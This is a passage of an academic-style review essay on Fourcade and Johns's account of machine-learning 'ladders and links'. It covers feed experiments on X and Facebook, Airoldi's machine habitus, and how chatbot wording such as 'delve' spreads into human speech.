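Tinder has since extended its matching by taste. IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026) reports that it promoted an AI feature called Chemistry at an event in March 2026, while its parent company was losing paying subscribers. eWeek's *Tinder’s Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches* describes a daily recommendation based on people's profiles, their answers to questions, their activity in the app and, if they agree, the photos on their phones. Matching by taste evidently needs at least as much data as ranking by desirability did.

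### Do ladders and links need different algorithms?

Two short calculations show how loosely ladders match Bayesian methods and links match similarity-based ones.

Suppose 40% of a person's email is spam, and the word "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a message containing "prize" is spam is

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60) ≈ 0.93.

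A spam filter could use this number to rank messages from least to most suspicious. Instead, it compares the number with a cut-off, say 0.9, and puts the message in one of two folders, so here a Bayesian method produces categories.

X's feed does the reverse, producing a ranking from a measure of similarity. As ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains, the system represents each user and each post as a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If a user is (0.9, 0.1), a post at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a post at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. The system keeps the highest-scoring posts. According to xAI's *x algorithm* (2026), a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, then ranks these posts together with posts from accounts the user follows. The classification that Fourcade and Johns use puts neural networks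 in a third family, so their pairing leaves out the method that produces the final order on X, one of their main examples.

The spam filter divides a scale of probability in two, much as the clustering methods in Fourcade and Johns's footnote divide a scale of distance. Designers can therefore sort the same numbers to make a ladder or divide them to make groups. They can also turn a category back into a scale. Fourcade and Johns cite research on how the US National Security Agency judged people's national allegiance from their internet searches, and ask "How much of a US citizen are you, really?" Since users see only the output, the most socially important step is the last one, where a company decides what to do with the numbers.

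### Two experiments on feeds

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether an algorithmic feed changes whom people follow and what they think. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its two feeds, and the researchers paid Americans to use one of them, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The experiment could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

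Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions.

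Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Among 556 people who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of the others. The researchers also compared the chronological feeds that each group saw, or would have seen, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the feeds of the group that had used the algorithm. A link that the algorithm helped to form can therefore keep supplying content in a feed the algorithm doesn't rank.

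This is the best evidence so far for the article's claim that learning systems form associations that last. It is weaker evidence that the opinions last, because the researchers did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They inferred this from long-standing users of the algorithm, who may differ, in ways the survey did not record, from people who had chosen the chronological feed.

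Conservative posts also made up a larger share of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds (9.3%) than in their chronological ones (5.4%). This complicates the idea that feeds bring like together with like, because a system that did only that would have lowered the share. The pattern for political activists' posts was closer to homophily, since the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side.

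*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an earlier experiment that found no detectable effect on opinions. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with researchers at Meta, which could not block publication. The median American user got 50.4% of the content they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from those on the other side. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers moved like-minded sources down the feeds of some of the 23,377 participants. The share of content from these sources fell to 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

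The two studies' findings are more alike than their headlines suggest. Neither study found any effect on hostility between the parties, and neither changed opinions by taking something away from established users. The Facebook participants kept their friends, pages and groups, and they were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts that reached them. A null result would be expected if the accounts people follow preserve the effects of earlier recommendations, but also if Facebook's feed had never had much effect. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that results differed between newer and long-standing users. They acknowledge that their design could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use, and call for longer experiments or experiments on people who have just joined.

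## The political argument and the article's reception

Fourcade and Johns doubt that ties made as easily as following an account can support lasting political action. They accept that platforms help people with a shared experience find one another easily. In the #MeToo movement, women who described sexual harassment or assault on social media discovered how many others had similar stories. The Gilets Jaunes, who began protesting against French fuel taxes in 2018, organised largely through Facebook and had no leaders. But such ties connect only one part of a person's life to one part of another's. Two people who block a roundabout together over fuel tax may agree about little else, and Fourcade and Johns think groups like this might struggle to keep a common purpose.

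Fourcade and Johns call this part of their argument tentative, and they say little about what happens after a movement's members drift apart. Thin ties can still have lasting effects if courts, employers or newspapers act on what a movement has exposed.

Ranking also makes collective action harder. People whom a system classifies badly may try to improve their own position or look for a workaround before they think of challenging the classification. Uber drivers and people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk find it hard even to talk to their fellow workers.

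When people do unite, their cause may be hateful. The far-right movement Britain First built a following on social media until Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and YouTube expelled it. It moved to TikTok, which also banned it, and then to the Russian platform VKontakte. Fourcade and Johns conclude that nothing about machine learning makes the groups it helps to form inclusive, so platforms have to keep testing them.

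Fourcade and Johns also worry that online generosity may stand in for public welfare. A public health service pays for an operation because the patient is entitled to it, whereas crowdfunding pays for it only if enough people see the appeal and feel moved to give. They suggest that social media might even crowd out public institutions, but they offer no evidence of this. Many people presumably turn to crowdfunding because insurance or the state has already failed to help them.

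### Users who act together

Some groups have learned to use the technology against its owners or each other. Antisemitic Twitter users put triple brackets around the names of Jewish people to direct online mobs at them, and non-Jewish users later put the same brackets around their own names in solidarity. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, K-pop fans flooded racist hashtags with clips of their favourite performers. Another group taught a Microsoft chatbot, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, to post inflammatory comments.

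Only the chatbot clearly learned something different as a result. The music fans changed what people would find under a hashtag, which would have worked even on a site with no learning system. But both groups succeeded by producing a large amount of data at once, and Fourcade and Johns see no reason why only people who want to cause division should use such methods.

### Reassembling the machine

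Two common remedies for harmful algorithms are to build in ethical principles during design and to audit or certify finished systems. Fourcade and Johns consider both insufficient, because both remedies treat social conflict as something outside the technology that engineers can deal with before or after they build it. In their view, inequality is part of how these systems normally work. Suppose an auditor finds that a feed shows women's posts to fewer people than similar posts by men, and the company corrects this. Women and men would still be competing, now on equal terms, under rules that the company sets for its own profit.

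The home-services platform's switch from star ratings to thumbs up or down is a useful test of this argument. The switch closed the racial gap in pay, so technical fixes can achieve more than Fourcade and Johns suggest. But everyone's pay still depended on customers' ratings, which is what Fourcade and Johns most object to.

Fourcade and Johns propose to "reassemble the machine", a play on the title of Latour's book *Reassembling the Social*. They want people to see machine learning as Latour saw society, as a set of parts that they could put together differently. These parts include data, computers, property rights, and the lobbying that keeps all of them in a few companies' hands. Fourcade and Johns want such arrangements to become matters of political negotiation, and do not expect appeals to ethics to persuade the companies to share power.

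Fourcade and Johns don't say whether governments should break up the companies, tax them or take them over. They anticipate this complaint, writing that it is "not our aim to set out a program" and that the task belongs to society as a whole. That is a fair limit for a theoretical article, but it lets them avoid a difficulty in their argument. They blame the pursuit of profit for much of what platforms do, but they also hold that any system aiming at efficiency and relevance would reward active users. If so, people would also compete for the top of a publicly owned feed, and changing the owner would not be enough. They come closest to describing a different design when they discuss WeChat's features for meeting strangers.

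### Airoldi's machine habitus

Few later authors have criticized the article directly. More have cited it in passing or worked on the same problem without citing it.

The book closest to the article in subject is *Machine Habitus* (2022) by the Italian sociologist Massimo Airoldi. Airoldi takes Bourdieu's idea of habitus, which Fourcade and Johns had used to describe people, and applies it to software. He argues that a learning system acquires its own dispositions because it learns from data that an unequal society has produced. Rödl explains in a review that this happens in three stages. Designers first give the system a purpose. They then train it on a large body of general data, which Airoldi compares to a child's early upbringing. Finally, the system adapts to particular users, much as an adult adapts to a workplace. A music service might learn from millions of listeners that opera and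 rap rarely go together, and then learn from one listener that she enjoys both.

Airoldi also asks whether a system strengthens or changes the cultural boundaries between groups, and whether it does so for single users or across a whole platform. The service strengthens a boundary for one person if it recommends only more opera to an opera lover, whereas a redesign that mixes genres for all users may move the boundary for all of them. These questions add to ladders and links, which describe how a system orders people but not whether the new order differs from the old one.

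In *Konehabitus nyt!*, an interview with Rannisto and Tikka (2023), Airoldi said the central idea of his book came to him in spring 2019, more than a year before Fourcade and Johns's article appeared, so he did not get it from them. His book lists the article among its references, and in the interview he cites it once, for the image of data-hungry machines.

Rödl warns that readers who know actor-network theory may find parts of Airoldi's book redundant. He also points out that Airoldi says little about how a platform's design affects everyday life. Fourcade and Johns are stronger on this, since they discuss features such as infinite scroll and notifications.

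Even so, at least one recent survey of the field, Solaroli and Garzonio's *A Sociological Eye on AI* (2026), uses Airoldi's term, machine habitus, to explain why the biases of generative AI are more than technical errors. The survey cites "The Society of Algorithms", a 2021 review article that Fourcade wrote with Jenna Burrell, but not *Loops, ladders and links*.

### The authors' later books

Fourcade returned to ladders with Kieran Healy in *The Ordinal Society* (2024). They argue that organisations now use digital records to score and match people in most areas of life, and that people tend to accept the results as deserved because the records describe their own behaviour. They also rename their earlier concept of übercapital "eigencapital". Like the 2020 article, the book deals with how people come to know themselves through data. But Fourcade and Healy had worked on rankings together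 since 2013, so it is hard to say how much of the book comes from the article.

Johns returned to international organisations in *#Help* (2023), a study of how digital tools are changing humanitarian work. The people recorded in humanitarian data have often not signed up for anything, unlike the social media users discussed in "Loops, Ladders and Links".

### Coils and hidden categories

Beer's *The problem of researching a recursive society* (2022) also discusses recursivity, the term in the article's subtitle, but does not cite the article. Beer draws mainly on the philosopher Yuk Hui and also refers to Airoldi. He examines what happens when feedback loops have run for years and feed into one another. For example, someone's viewing history may reflect old recommendations, which reflected even older ones. Beer calls this layering a "data coil" and argues that it leaves researchers without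 a starting point, because data about people's behaviour already contain the effects of earlier algorithms.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trace how a taste or an opinion began. Beer also doubts that researchers can use whole coils to identify causes, but an experiment doesn't need to go back to the beginning. The studies of X's feed and of the Chinese video app assigned people to groups at random, so the groups had similar histories on average, and later differences between them showed the effect of the change. Such experiments cannot show what the same people would have been like without any algorithms.

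*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) does not cite the 2020 article either, although Fourcade co-wrote both. Farrell and Fourcade start from the political scientist James Scott's account of "high modernism", in which governments sorted people into broad categories to tax and control them. Those categories were often crude, but people could see and fight them. Farrell and Fourcade argue that machine learning sorts people into narrow, shifting groups that they may not know about, then adjusts the groups based on how people react.

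Their main example is credit in the United States. When lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, anyone could see it on a map. Individual credit scores made it harder for people to see that they shared a grievance. Later systems use even weaker signals, such as how much charge a person usually keeps in her phone battery, and few people would think to organise around that.

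This explains weak solidarity more clearly than the thin ties Fourcade and Johns describe, because people can't unite as members of a group if they don't know they are in it. It also seems to conflict with the article's description of users who study the system and perform for it. Both can be true of the same platform, though, since a user can count her likes but usually can't see whom the system has grouped her with.

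### Does generative AI need a different account?

The systems in the 2020 article mostly choose among existing items such as posts, profiles and videos, while a chatbot writes new sentences. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) argue in *Technohybridism* that this difference needs its own account. They discuss the article briefly, though more directly than the other authors here, and place it beside Airoldi's book among theories of sorting, ranking and recommending. They focus on what they call recursive semantic normalization, in which people and institutions repeatedly adopt wording from machines until it helps to change or maintain how a community uses language.

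Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish this process from the earlier theories in three ways. First, in Fourcade and Johns's account the loop mainly changes people's dispositions and positions, whereas Liapis and Panagopoulos are interested in patterns of language, including the distinctions people draw and the conclusions they consider reasonable. Second, the influence now comes from producing new wording instead of selecting existing items. Third, they ask how a common phrase becomes a norm, a question they think the earlier theories leave undeveloped where language is concerned.

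For example, suppose teachers at a school use a chatbot to write feedback on essays, and some of its phrases become popular. Even if no teacher knows that the phrases came from a machine, Liapis and Panagopoulos would call them norms once teachers correct pupils who write differently, everyone expects the phrases, or the school puts them in its marking guide.

They do not claim that this has happened. They divide the possible effects into four levels: single words, set phrases and text formats, ways of framing an argument, and concepts. The evidence is substantial only for words. The evidence on framing comes from single-session experiments, and there is none yet for concepts. They cite estimates that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed by a language model, but a scientist can accept a model's wording without using it in conversation.

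### What happened to "delve"

The best evidence that people also absorb such wording comes from speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts, and they have since extended their data to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged unscripted, because someone reading from a script might be reading ChatGPT's words. To find the words ChatGPT prefers, they had it polish texts people had written before its release. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list. They then predicted how common each word would have become without ChatGPT, using other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided and whose use had changed in a similar way before November 2022.

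Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was 44% higher than predicted. It was 32% higher in education podcasts and 31% higher in business podcasts, though the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. Sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than predicted, 13 of them clearly so.

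Use of "delve" then fell as people came to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts. The increases in "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" lasted.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

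The experiment shows that a chatbot can change how people speak, at least for a few minutes. The podcasts suggest a much longer effect, but they can't show whether a speaker picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, an article or a colleague. The effect in the experiment was about as large as researchers find when two people talk to each other, so people may copy chatbots much as they copy each other. However, an unusually large number of people talk to the same few models.

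### How far the 2020 account extends

In his 2023 interview with Rannisto and Tikka, Airoldi said that ChatGPT added nothing new to the idea of machine habitus, since a spam filter and a large language model both absorb patterns from society. He is right about what the two systems absorb, but the comparison works less well for their output, because people can learn new words from a language model and not from a spam filter. Liapis and Panagopoulos are right that this channel from machine to user is different.

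The article's broad idea still covers the spread of "delve", because Fourcade and Johns count imitation and the borrowing of styles as social learning. A podcaster who picks up the word is therefore learning socially from a machine. It is less certain that the machine learns in return. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that wording can spread from person to person even if nobody retrains the model, but then only people change, and the exchange is not fully recursive. The decline of "delve" comes closer to a full loop, since people took up the word and then began to avoid it, and later versions of OpenAI's models used it less. Yakura and colleagues describe the change in the models as a reaction by the company, so engineers may have closed the loop deliberately.

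Ladders and links explain less about chatbot use. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email has no audience, no visible score and no group of similar users to join. Companies do use people's ratings to train chatbots, but those ratings rank the chatbot's answers rather than its users.

Ranking returns when other people hear language shaped by AI. Yakura and colleagues suggest that listeners may come to associate words like "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI. Liapis and Panagopoulos, following Bourdieu, add that chatbots can help people who never learned the official language of complaints and applications, while more confident writers can show their competence by avoiding the phrases chatbots use. Here people do the ranking themselves, on a kind of ladder that Bourdieu described long before social media.

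The political argument carries over more easily, because a few companies now supply wording to very large numbers of people. Liapis and Panagopoulos are more specific than Fourcade and Johns about what to do. They want schools, journals, courts and public offices to ask where a phrase came from, and which alternatives it would displace, before writing it into a marking guide or a template. They also see value in having many different models, trained to preserve variety. An institution could adopt the first proposal on its own, but the second depends largely on the companies that build the models.
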